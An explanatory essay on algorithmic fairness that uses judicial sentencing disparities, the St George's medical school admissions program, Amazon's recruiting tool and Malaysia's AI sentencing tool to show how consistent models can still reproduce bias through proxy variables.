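# Whether a uniformly applied AI model can still discriminate

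## The argument for consistent machine decisions

Courts and public agencies use statistical models, and increasingly other kinds of AI, to help decide who goes free before trial, how long a sentence should be and who gets parole. A common argument for using them is that human judges often treat similar cases differently, while a model applies the same criteria to everyone. Such a model is a uniform rule, meaning that it gives the same output for the same inputs, whoever the person is. The further claim that a uniform rule cannot discriminate is much less secure, because such a rule can still harm one group more than another.

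Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), the opening speech from a debate at a British media law conference, argues for AI judges. Its byline credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "as told to" the lawyer Zoe McCallum. The speech argues that an AI judge does not get hungry or have a "difficult morning", and that it would be more consistent than any human on both law and facts because it would have read every judgment in every legal database. To the objection that AI is biased, the speech replies that the human bench is not balanced either (1.6 percent of judges are Black and 70 percent are former barristers) and that developers can at least choose what an AI learns from.

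Two people with the same record who committed the same crime should not get different sentences because they had different judges. Marvin Frankel, a US federal judge who campaigned for sentencing reform in the 1970s, called the nearly unchecked power of judges over sentences "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks this misdescribes the job. *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (Scottish Legal News, June 2026) reports his view that judging needs empathy as well as analytical logic, and that a judge's work "can never be impersonal". If he is right, some apparent inconsistency may come from judges attending to things that no case file records. But that would justify only variation that arises from the cases themselves, and there is a fair amount of evidence that decisions also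 vary with the judge and the time of day.

### How far judges differ

The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, in three sessions separated by meal breaks. Prisoners won about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session. The rate then fell to nearly zero and returned to about 65 percent after the break. The pattern held after controlling for the gravity of the crime, time served, earlier imprisonments and plans for rehabilitation. The paper cautiously suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision to leave the prisoner in prison.

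Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal that year. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they get parole less often anyway. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that they did not report whether it stayed as large.

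Glöckner argues that scheduling could produce the drop in favourable rulings without any effect of hunger. Favourable rulings took longer, at 7.4 minutes on average against 5.2 for refusals. Glöckner simulated a perfectly rational judge who has a rough time limit for each session and postpones any case that looks too long to finish before lunch. With five minutes left, 46 percent of the cases heading for refusal would still fit, but only 12 percent of those heading for release. The last slots therefore fill up with refusals, and the postponed case opens the next session, which pushes the opening rate of favourable rulings above the average. The simulated drop was about as large as the one in the real data. However, the explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues deny that the judges did. Without that foresight, the simulated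 drop shrank to roughly 15 percent, and even that depended on the original team's decision to discard the last 5 percent of cases in each session.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) studied 804 newly collected rulings from the same parole system and included the late cases. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. In the new rulings, approval fell from 60 percent to around 30 percent. The team checked for the presence of lawyers in several ways, tested some of Glöckner's predictions, and found little sign that either explained the fall. There is probably some order effect, about half the size of the one in the original study, but its cause is unknown.

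That is a weak foundation for replacing judges. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) found that the hungry judge study is widely cited in the literature on AI in law and argued that it does not belong there, because almost any automated system looks like an urgent improvement over judges whose rulings depend on when they last ate. The Inforrm speech also uses the study, though a footnote notes that others contest it. Retellings rarely mention that the prisoner's ethnicity had no significant effect on the rulings in the original study. If the judges were being arbitrary, they disadvantaged whoever came up late in the session, whether Jewish or Arab.

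The consistency argument does not depend on the hungry judge study. Many courts assign cases more or less at random. TRAC, a nonpartisan data project that follows US immigration courts, explains that random assignment gives judges on the same court a roughly equivalent mix of cases, provided each judge hears enough of them. Any lasting difference in outcomes then has to come from the judges.

Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used this lottery to study more than 600,000 US federal defendants from 2000 to 2009. A 1974 study had found that a defendant who got three years from one judge would have got twenty from another. Congress responded in 1984 with a law that led to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which set a range of months for each combination of offence and record. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory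 in *United States v. Booker*, and two rulings in 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, loosened them further. Yang found that being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average, or harsher than roughly five colleagues in six, added 2.6 months to a defendant's prison sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings.

Federal sentencing guidelines are about as close as the subject comes to a direct test. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe sentencing guidelines as primitive algorithms, and the federal record suggests that they made sentences more consistent. One earlier study that Yang reviews put the expected gap between two judges at 17 percent of sentence length just before the guidelines and 11 percent after. The gap grew again when the courts relaxed the guidelines. But another study that Yang reviews found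 that the identity of the judge explained only about 2.3 percent of the variation in sentences even before the guidelines. Most of the variation comes from other things, above all the crimes and the defendants' records.

In other settings the judge seems to matter more. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in New York City the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth did. The widest ranges come from asylum cases. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), one judge in the San Francisco court granted 97.1 percent of claims over six years and another granted 4.8 percent. In New York City the extremes were 92.4 and 2.6 percent.

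*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), a reanalysis of 120,483 asylum applications, gives two reasons for caution about these extremes. Some judges may get more cases of a particular kind, such as those involving minors, and the gap between the two most extreme judges in a court may be a poor guide to the gap between an ordinary pair. It therefore compares each judge only with colleagues who could have received the same case. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used statistical controls instead in a 2016 report. It estimated that, for applicants with the same average characteristics, grant rates still varied between courts by 29 percentage points among people who had applied on their own initiative and by 38 points among those who had applied as a defence against deportation.

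According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), immigration judges denied 94 percent of asylum cases in June 2026. By then, after a wave of firings, resignations and new appointments, only 43 percent of the judges deciding cases that fiscal year had served before President Trump took office. When the average denial rate is that high, judges have little room to differ, so the outcome presumably depends less than it used to on which judge hears the case. That alone doesn't show that the decisions have become more accurate, because a court that refused every applicant would also be perfectly consistent.

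Some of the disagreement between judges is also systematic. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted small decision trees, flowcharts of at most five yes-or-no steps, to the bail rulings of 21 magistrates. Excluding rulings that no good model could predict, the trees reproduced at least 85 percent of the decisions for 17 of the 21. Age, earlier warrants and certain types of crime mattered across magistrates, but the weight of these factors and the influence of others differed substantially from one magistrate to the next. A defendant in that court seems to face one of several fairly stable rules, with chance determining which one applies. Replacing these rules with a single model would remove that element of chance, but it would also mean choosing among the rules or averaging them.

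### How a model gets its rule

These models mostly learn from past cases, which their builders collect as training data. Each case has inputs, such as age, charge and prior convictions, and a target, which is the recorded outcome the model must predict, for instance whether the person was later rearrested. The training procedure starts with a weight for each input and calculates a prediction for every case. It measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, repeating this until further adjustment stops helping. The builders then test the model on cases they held back, to check that the weights capture a general pattern and not quirks of the training data.

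Training the simplest kind of model produces a list of numbers. Each earlier failure to appear in court might add two points, and each decade of age might subtract one. The sum is a risk score, which expresses how likely a person is to have the predicted outcome. More elaborate models allow the inputs to interact, but they too are fixed arithmetic once trained. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore call such a predictor "necessarily consistent". Chatbots are less consistent, since they may answer the same question differently on a second run. Even so, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found far more disagreement among people than among language models, across different model families, settings and prompts. In some experiments, models also follow the law more closely than judges do.

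This procedure does not test whether the recorded outcomes were just. When the target is a past sentence, a model succeeds by reproducing what judges did. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes how researchers sorted a body of judgments by province and trained a separate "virtual judge" on each province's share. Each virtual judge learned its region's sentencing habits, including implicit biases, and the researchers could then measure how much the virtual judges disagreed about the same case. Each one applied a uniform rule, but the rules differed because the provinces had been sentencing differently.

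Withholding a protected attribute from a model often prevents discrimination less well than people expect. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids basing decisions. The remaining data may include a proxy variable, which is correlated with the protected attribute and can carry its information into the decision. Neighbourhood is the standard example. Where people of different races live in different places, a model that isn't given race can recover much of this information from an address. Chatziathanasiou raises the same worry about risk assessment in criminal courts, where software may leave out race but keep criteria correlated with it.

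### Noise, systematic bias and a three-month gap

Two kinds of error are at work here, and the consistency argument is about only one of them. Noise is unwanted scatter in decisions about cases that are alike. Systematic bias is an average error in one direction; the kind at issue here falls more heavily on one group. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed by Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, defined the pair compactly: bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability. Kahneman thought the equation that connects them trivial and extremely important:

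mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose that the right answer is known, and call the average error b. Any single error is then b plus some deviation d, where the deviations sum to zero because b is the average. The square of a single error is b² + 2bd + d². When this is averaged over all the decisions, the middle term vanishes, leaving b², the bias squared, plus the average of d², which is the noise squared. Reducing either part while the other stays the same therefore reduces the total.

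In an invented example, judges give members of group A 24 months on average and members of group B 27 months for the same offence and the same record. Within each group, sentences have a standard deviation of 8 months. If 24 months is the right sentence, the mean squared error is 0 + 64 = 64 for group A and 9 + 64 = 73 for group B.

Now a model learns the averages and applies them to everyone, which removes the scatter. Group A's error falls from 64 to 0 and group B's from 73 to 9, a large improvement for both by this measure. But the three-month gap is unchanged, and in one respect it is starker. Under the judges, if sentences follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of group B would get a shorter sentence than a randomly chosen member of group A about 40 percent of the time. Under the model, every member of group B serves three months more than every otherwise identical member of group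 A.

All this assumes that the model can distinguish the groups. Suppose instead that group membership is not an input, the groups are equally large, and they live in two neighbourhoods, one four-fifths A and the other four-fifths B. If neighbourhood is an input, the model learns to give 24.6 months in the first and 26.4 in the second. Without that input, it gives everyone 25.5 months.

| Who decides | Average for A (months) | Average for B (months) | Gap | Squared error, A | Squared error, B |
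|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 24 | 27 | 3 | 64 | 73 |
| Model that sees the group | 24 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Model that sees the neighbourhood | 24.96 | 26.04 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 4.68 |
| Model that sees neither | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

With the proxy, about a third of the gap remains. Without it, the gap closes, but partly by lengthening group A's sentences by a month and a half, because the model still uses the judges' overall average as its standard. The model cannot identify 24 months as the right sentence. In real courts nobody knows the right sentence for certain either, which makes bias harder to measure than noise. Disagreement between two judges on the same file is enough to reveal noise, but measuring bias requires somebody to say what the sentence should have been.

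Uniformity makes bias much easier to find. With a scatter of 8 months, a researcher would need the sentences of about 110 comparable people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-month gap. With the model that sees the group, one file is enough for a counterfactual test, in which the researcher changes one fact in the file, here the group, and checks whether the decision changes. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue more broadly that, under good regulation, the faults of algorithms are easier to diagnose and fix than those of human psychology. They also think that a model can either mirror past discrimination or undo it, depending on how people build it.

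### One gram of crack, one hundred of powder

A rule can work this way without a computer. In the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986, the US Congress set a minimum of five years in federal prison for dealing in 5 grams of crack cocaine or 500 grams of powder cocaine. The Sentencing Guidelines then built this 100-to-1 ratio into their ranges for other quantities. Crack is powder cocaine cooked with baking soda and water, but many in Congress believed it was far more addictive and led to more violence.

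The rule did not mention race and set the same thresholds for every defendant, but its effect was very uneven. According to the Sentencing Commission, about 82 percent of the people federal courts sentenced for crack in fiscal 2006 were Black, compared with 27 percent of those sentenced for powder cocaine. The form of the drug worked much like a proxy variable for race. Whether such a rule counts as unlawful discrimination depends on the legal test, which differs from country to country, but it did little to help Black defendants that every judge applied the rule faithfully.

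The *Kimbrough* ruling of 2007 was about this ratio. Derrick Kimbrough faced 19 to 22.5 years under the guidelines for drug and gun offences. Had all the drugs been powder, the range would have been about 8 to 9 years. The trial judge thought the crack range disproportionate and sentenced him to 15 years, and the Supreme Court held that judges may depart from the guidelines because they disagree with the policy behind them. The freedom to reject a racially lopsided rule also made sentences depend more on who the judge was. Yang found that the gap between harsh and lenient judges had doubled after two rulings, one of which was *Kimbrough*.

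Researchers disagree about whether that freedom widened or narrowed racial gaps overall. Yang cites the Sentencing Commission, which found larger racial differences after *Booker*, but also researchers who found no significant change in sentence length, and others who blamed the recent increases mainly on mandatory minimums, the most rigid rules in the system.

Congress revised the ratio in the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010, which raised the five-year threshold for crack from 5 grams to 28 and so reduced the ratio to about 18 to 1. In 2018, Congress allowed people serving sentences under the old ratio to ask for a reduction. The 2010 change took 24 years to arrive, but it applied to every new case at once, and no one could have changed the private habits of several hundred judges that way. For most of those 24 years, until *Booker* made the guidelines advisory in 2005, the rule largely protected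 defendants from the unfairness of drawing a judge with strong personal views about crack, but it was unfair in another way to nearly everyone sentenced under it. Any model that learns from past decisions raises the same question of which kinds of unfairness uniformity removes and which it leaves.

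## A medical school's admissions program that copied its selectors

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. Its staff interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70 percent of those, so most of the applicants they rejected never got past the first screening, which was based on a written form. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, began writing a program in the 1970s to take over this screening. By 1982 the program was doing all of the screening.

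Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also wanted consistency, which some people now hope to get from AI judges. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that later investigated the school, wrote that "his aim was to remove any inconsistencies in the selection" (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*).

### Fitting the program to the panel

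Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years, added every criterion they seemed to treat as relevant to the program, and kept adjusting it until its decisions matched theirs. He did by hand roughly what a training procedure does automatically, with the panel's gradings as the target. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979 the program had reached a "90-95% correlation with the gradings of the selection panel".

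Later accounts, such as IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, usually report this correlation as agreement on 90 to 95 percent of applicants, which is a different claim. A correlation measures how closely two sets of gradings rise and fall together, and its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. Correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 give shares of 81 and 90 percent. Under either interpretation, the panel was already fairly predictable, so the program had less inconsistency to remove than its purpose suggests, although joint gradings may have masked disagreements between individual selectors.

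The panel habitually marked down women and ethnic minority applicants, so the program had weights for sex and race. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth.

The size of these weights is less certain than most retellings suggest. IEEE Spectrum attributes to the Commission the finding that a non-European name could bring a 15-point penalty and that women received a penalty of three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson do not give either number, but a first-hand account fits them. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) describes seeing an administrator, William Evans, entering an application in November 1986, when Collier was a senior lecturer at the school. Collier asked Evans to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, then as female and non-Caucasian. The score rose from 19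 to 37, a difference of 18 points, which matches the two penalties combined. Lower scores were better, and Evans explained that the first applicant would get an interview and the second would not.

Collier had run a counterfactual test that changed two facts at once. Franglen came into the room while Collier was there, and Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop. Franglen replied that it "used to be worse."

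Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission, which published its findings on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. A minister told Parliament in a written answer that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, *St Georges Medical School*, 1988). The Commission decided not to serve a formal non-discrimination notice. The school tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

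Lowry and Macpherson report that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or race. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) gives the same figure but describes it as the number of non-Caucasian applicants affected in one year. The figure is probably best treated as an upper estimate that may or may not include white women. Sixty is only 3 percent of all applicants, which may help explain why Franglen could assure an internal review that the rules would have only marginal effects. But the applicants at risk were a much smaller group, whose size is unknown because the school did not record how many minority applicants it had.

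### Why better agreement meant more discrimination

Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. Suppose an early version had used only academic results. It would have disagreed with the panel about many applicants. Some disagreements would have been random, such as when a selector was generous one afternoon, and no weighting of the information on the form could have predicted them. But in most disagreements about applicants with non-European names, the program would have recommended an interview and the panel would have rejected the applicant. Adding a penalty for those names would have corrected many of these apparent mistakes at once. The program would have matched the panel best when its penalty was about as large as the selectors' own.

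Fitting a program to past decisions therefore tends to remove the noise and keep the systematic bias, as in the invented sentencing example. The program learns a steady prejudice the same way it learns a steady preference for good chemistry grades, because both help predict what the panel will do. Sentencing tools that learn from past sentences carry the same risk, and in some later experiments language models became more biased as they matched judges more closely.

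The school used agreement with the panel to decide whether the program was good enough to take over, and this test favored a biased program over a fairer one. The Commission's estimate allows a rough calculation of how much. If the school had a fixed number of interviews to give, a program that ignored race and sex would have interviewed those 60 people and turned away 60 others, changing 120 decisions out of 2,000, or 6 percent. If the panel would have made all 120 decisions the discriminatory way, the fairer program would have agreed with it six percentage points less often than the biased one, for instance on 89 percent of applicants instead of 95 percent.

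Averaging several people's prejudices changes who suffers from them, so "merely reflecting" is a little too generous to the program. Suppose three selectors each read a third of the forms, and one gives every applicant with a non-European name a 45-point penalty while the other two give none. Two-thirds of those applicants then face no penalty. A program fitted to all three selectors would penalize every one of those applicants by about 15 points. The average penalty is the same, and the number of people who lose an interview could go up or down, depending on how many are close to the cut-off. But no applicant can now avoid the penalty by being assigned to a fair selector. How far the selectors at St George's differed in this way is unknown.

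People sometimes describe St George's as an early case of machine learning, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) treats the old admission files as the program's training data. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that Franglen consciously put sex and ethnicity into his program, whereas systems today often find such correlations without anyone choosing them. This difference affects how much blame he deserves and how easily somebody else could find the problem, but it matters less for the mechanism. According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen told the internal review that the rules came from data on previous admissions. This was true but a poor defence, since the data recorded what he and his colleagues had decided.

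Some evidence also suggests that the panel was wrong about the people it turned down. Younge reports that 37 percent of the school's non-Caucasian students had got in through clearing, compared with 11 percent of its Caucasian students. Clearing is how British universities fill their remaining places once exam results are out. Some of these students may have been rejected by other medical schools rather than this one, but they had the grades, and selectors somewhere had passed over them the first time.

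### Discrimination in writing

Clearing also helps to explain why the school did not appear to have a problem. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, and that St George's had a better record than most medical schools in London. They found this "more worrying than reassuring" because of what it implied about the other schools. *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem* (Buckley, 2016) quotes a spokesperson for the Commission who saw no reason to think that the school's selectors discriminated more than those at other institutions.

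If that is right, the program made the school's discrimination unusually easy to detect without making the school unusually unfair. Nobody could use the racial make-up of a medical school's student body to show that it was discriminating, because nobody knew the racial make-up of its applicants. The Commission wanted the national form to include a question on racial origin, and Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that minorities would have to identify themselves in order to be protected. The admissions services began monitoring applicants by race in 1990.

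Even with that information, human selection remained hard to judge, whereas Collier had needed only one application form and a few minutes to test the program. Times Higher Education quoted Aneez Esmail, a lecturer in general practice, as saying that for nearly a decade "almost no medical schools published information on their admissions processes". McManus (1998), in *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997*, finally analysed nearly 93,000 applications from about 19,000 people. Ethnic minority applicants were at a disadvantage at some schools, to varying degrees. Women were no longer at a disadvantage, and men now did worse at nearly half the schools. McManus warned that these gaps did not prove discrimination, because the data did not include predicted grades, personal statements or references, any of which might have explained them.

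But someone still has to inspect the program to find the discrimination. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 Evans complained internally that the program discriminated, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Younge reports that the school said it had no idea race was in the program and that nobody had raised the point during reviews, which is hard to reconcile with Evans's complaint. The Commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who did know failed to report it. IEEE Spectrum adds that many of the staff considered the program beyond question. It screened applicants for four years, during which anyone who asked could have seen the penalties. If the Commission's upper estimate held throughout, about 240 people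 may have lost an interview.

After the investigation, the school scrapped the program and adopted new procedures that satisfied the Commission. Scrapping the program could not have been enough by itself, because selection would have gone back to the sort of panel whose decisions the program had matched so closely. For this reason, Younge was not surprised that the National Union of Students still suspected discrimination in student selection in 1995.

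### Amazon's recruiting tool

In October 2018, thirty years after the Commission's report, news broke that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for ranking job applicants. The tool learned from the company's past recruitment, and it had marked down graduates of women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women". The statistician Lumley (2018) responded with an imaginary interview in which an expert explains that the developers should have foreseen the danger and audited the results. The questioner assumes they are discussing Amazon until the expert reveals at the end that the subject was St George's.

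Lumley also corrects a common explanation, which is that the tool preferred men because most of Amazon's technical staff were men. A model that predicts whether an applicant will succeed should not be affected by that alone. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires one in ten of each. Nine-tenths of the new staff are men, but a women's college on a résumé has no bearing on the applicant's chances, and the model has no reason to give it a weight. If the company hires only five of the women, the college begins to predict rejection and the model will mark it down. (A cruder tool, which just looked for résumés similar to those of existing staff, could penalise women simply for being rare.)

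*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) likewise identifies unequal hiring rates as the main cause and offers two possible explanations for them. Past hiring decisions may have been a flawed measure of applicants' quality, as at St George's, or fewer suitable women may have applied because women had been discouraged from technical careers. A model trained on the hiring record would learn the same pattern in either case, and the record alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

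Amazon's tool was harder to fix than Franglen's program would have been. His program gave sex and race each a weight, which he could have set to zero. In a tool that reads résumés, colleges, clubs, sports and turns of phrase can all indicate sex, so removing one word leaves the other clues in place. Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that in certain contexts nobody will ever be able to separate legitimate criteria from forbidden ones, because, as a Jotwell review of the article explains, the legitimate criteria also act as proxies for the forbidden ones. Franglen would have had a similar problem if he had removed the two weights and kept adjusting the others to match the panel.

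Collier's test is also harder to run on a résumé, where changing the applicant's sex may mean rewriting half the page. It is still much easier to run on a model than on a recruiter. A company can put thousands of altered résumés through a model in an afternoon, and a simple ranking tool of this kind, at least, will not detect the test and discriminate less because of it.

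## Malaysia's sentencing tool and the removal of race

Since February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on the island of Borneo, have used an AI tool that recommends sentences based on past ones. Its developer, a state government firm called Sarawak Information Systems, said it had removed race from the algorithm in response to concerns about bias. It is unknown whether proxies for race among the remaining inputs still affect the recommendations.

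### The first two defendants

The pilot began with drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). The tool was trained on cases decided between 2014 and 2019. David Wong, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, said that people everywhere complain about inconsistent sentencing, where one offender gets a year and another only a fine. He said of the tool, "I can assure you it will lead to consistency of sentencing" (Ker, *Artificial intelligence is helping courts in Sabah decide jail time*, 2020).

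The courts also wanted to save time. In *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, Liew interviewed Wong's successor, Abang Iskandar Abang Hashim, who said that a judge takes at least an hour to read the past cases lawyers submit, while the tool takes a few minutes.

A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used the tool on 19 February 2020 to sentence two men who had pleaded guilty to possessing drugs. Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary makes history using artificial intelligence* reports that Denis Modili had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine and the other man had 0.16 grams. The tool recommended 10 months in prison for Modili, and the magistrate gave him 12. It recommended 9 months for the other man, and the magistrate gave him 9.

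The man with sixteen times as much methamphetamine got the shorter recommendation, so something other than quantity must have made the difference. *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* (Daud, 2022) lists the weight of the drugs, the defendant's age and his job history as inputs for this offence, so age or job history may explain the difference. Modili was already serving eight months for another drug offence, which may also explain it if the tool took his record into account.

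The courts have disclosed little about how the tool works. In *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, Khong and Ho (2022) had to hypothesise about its components from the judgment, and they discuss two standard methods. Linear regression would add up weighted inputs to predict a number of months. Logistic regression would turn a similar sum into the probability of a particular outcome. Daud reports that the 10-month recommendation came with a probability of 54.31 percent, which fits the second method. If that figure means what it appears to mean, the model put the chance of some other sentence at nearly 46 percent. Defendants like Modili had not all been getting the same sentence, and Wong wanted to remove this inconsistency.

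### From Borneo to the peninsula

The judiciary soon took the tool to the peninsula, where most Malaysians live. In July 2021, the office of the Federal Court's Chief Registrar announced that magistrates and Sessions Court judges would start using it that month, but only as a "quick guide and reference", according to The Star's *AI sentencing guideline to be implemented this month in the peninsula* (2021). Courts in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam began on 23 July with 20 offences. Eight were from the Penal Code, eight from the Road Transport Act and four from the Dangerous Drugs Act, according to *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (Sanghvi, See and colleagues, 2022). The plan was to add 30 more from August and the rest of the offences in the electronic court records from January 2022.

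The rollout seems to have fallen behind schedule. In April 2022 a spokesman for the Chief Justice still described the use of AI in courts as a trial, and the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) says the tools were "now being gradually introduced" across the peninsula. In October 2024 the Chief Justice said that courts "especially in Sabah" had used AI to guide sentencing, and stressed that it did not make the final decision (Free Malaysia Today, *Tech in courts must aid the poor in access to justice*, 2024).

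*Malaysia* (2026), a Blavatnik School of Government survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, reports that in July 2026 courts in several states were using the tool, judges had no mandatory AI training, and no rules dealt specifically with AI in criminal proceedings. The government expected to introduce a general AI bill in the second half of the year, but had published nothing to suggest that it would cover criminal procedure.

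The survey also lists the facts that a judge or magistrate enters into the extended system:

- age
- nationality
- occupation
- marital status
- prior criminal record
- the quantity of drugs, in drug cases

The system then recommends a sentencing range based on how courts in Sabah and Sarawak sentenced comparable cases. A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur who consults it therefore gets a recommendation based on sentencing habits in Borneo, which can reflect local conditions. The Kota Kinabalu magistrate, for example, went above the recommendation for Modili partly because drug cases were so common in the area. Using one model nationwide would make sentences more alike across Malaysia, but it would do so by spreading one region's standard, whether or not it was the best available.

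### How other inputs can replace race

Like the admissions program at St George's, the Malaysian tool learns from past decisions, so it can learn any prejudice in them. In the earlier sentencing example, a model given only the neighbourhood reproduced about a third of the gap between the groups. A similar example shows where that third comes from and how the share grows when the model has several proxies.

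Suppose that courts used to give members of group A 12 months on average and members of group B 18 months for the same offence and record. The groups are equally large. The developer removes group membership from the inputs but keeps whether the defendant does casual work, which is true of 80 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A. Within each group, judges gave the same sentences to people who did casual work and people who did not.

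Take 100 people from each group. The casual workers consist of 80 people from B and 20 from A, and their average past sentence is

(80 × 18 + 20 × 12) / 100 = 16.8 months.

The others consist of 20 people from B and 80 from A, and their average is

(20 × 18 + 80 × 12) / 100 = 13.2 months.

A model that sees only this input learns these two numbers and recommends one or the other to everybody. The average recommendation for each group is then

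group B: 0.8 × 16.8 + 0.2 × 13.2 = 16.08 months

group A: 0.2 × 16.8 + 0.8 × 13.2 = 13.92 months.

The gap has shrunk from 6 months to 2.16, so 36 percent of it is still there, although the judges never punished casual work.

The 36 percent is the square of 0.6, the difference between the shares of the two groups that do casual work (80 and 20 percent). The model learns from past sentences that are on average 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months longer for casual workers. It then recommends the extra 3.6 months for 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, which leaves an average gap of 0.6 × 3.6 = 2.16 months between the groups. Weak proxies therefore do little harm on their own. If 60 percent of group B and 40 percent of group A did casual work, only 4 percent of the original gap would remain, or about a week.

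But a sentencing tool has several inputs, which together can indicate a defendant's group more accurately than one alone. Suppose the model also takes marital status as an input, that 80 percent of B and 20 percent of A are unmarried, the same shares as for casual work, and that the two traits are unrelated within each group. The 200 people now fall into three categories.

| Inputs present | People from A | People from B | Recommendation (months) |
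|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 64 | 17.65 |
| One | 32 | 32 | 15.00 |
| Neither | 64 | 4 | 12.35 |

Each recommendation is again the average past sentence of the people in that row. For those with both, it is (4 × 12 + 64 × 18) / 68 = 17.65. The averages by group are

group B: 0.64 × 17.65 + 0.32 × 15 + 0.04 × 12.35 = 16.59 months

group A: 0.04 × 17.65 + 0.32 × 15 + 0.64 × 12.35 = 13.41 months.

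The gap is now about 3.2 months, or 53 percent of the original. A third input of the same kind would raise it to 66 percent, and five inputs in total would raise it to 81 percent. Real inputs usually overlap (married people tend to be older, for example), so each one adds less, but a model with a long list of personal details may be able to reconstruct most of the information its developer deleted.

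Removing race still helps group B, whose average sentence falls by almost a month and a half with two proxies. But part of the burden shifts to people the judges had not treated harshly. The 4 members of group A who are unmarried casual workers go from 12 months to 17.65 because their records resemble those of group B members.

The result can be much worse if a tool recommends only the most likely outcome, and Daud's description suggests that the Malaysian tool may do this when it chooses between a fine and prison. Suppose that courts used to jail 45 percent of group A and 55 percent of group B and fined everyone else, and that casual work is again the only input. Courts then jailed 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 53 percent of casual workers and 47 percent of the others. The tool would therefore recommend prison for all casual workers, who make up 80 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A, and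 fines for everyone else. The gap between the groups would grow from 10 percentage points to 60, even though the tool is perfectly consistent and does not use group membership.

The developer can do better than deleting the attribute by leaving group membership in while the model learns and neutralising it afterwards. In the example with 12 and 18 months, the model would attribute the whole six-month difference to group membership and give casual work no weight, since casual work made no difference within either group. The developer would then set group membership to the same value for everyone, halfway between the groups, and the model would recommend 15 months in every case. This would not help if the judges had been unduly harsh on casual workers regardless of group, and it would raise group A's sentences by three months.

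### What remains in the Malaysian tool

Nationality is the most conspicuous remaining input. It is correlated with ethnicity, so it could act as a proxy, but it could also be a source of discrimination itself. If courts in Sabah and Sarawak had been giving foreigners longer sentences than Malaysians for the same conduct, the model could learn this directly from the nationality data.

Liew reports that Abang Iskandar's list of inputs for the Borneo system also includes gender and "past acquittals". Gender is a protected attribute in many legal systems, so the developer appears to have removed one protected attribute, race, and kept another. Including acquittals is strange, because an acquitted person has not been found guilty. Liew does not explain whether they lengthen or shorten the recommended sentence. If they lengthen it, people whom the police often charge without enough evidence would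 face longer recommended sentences if later convicted, and any ethnic pattern in those charges would affect the tool's recommendations.

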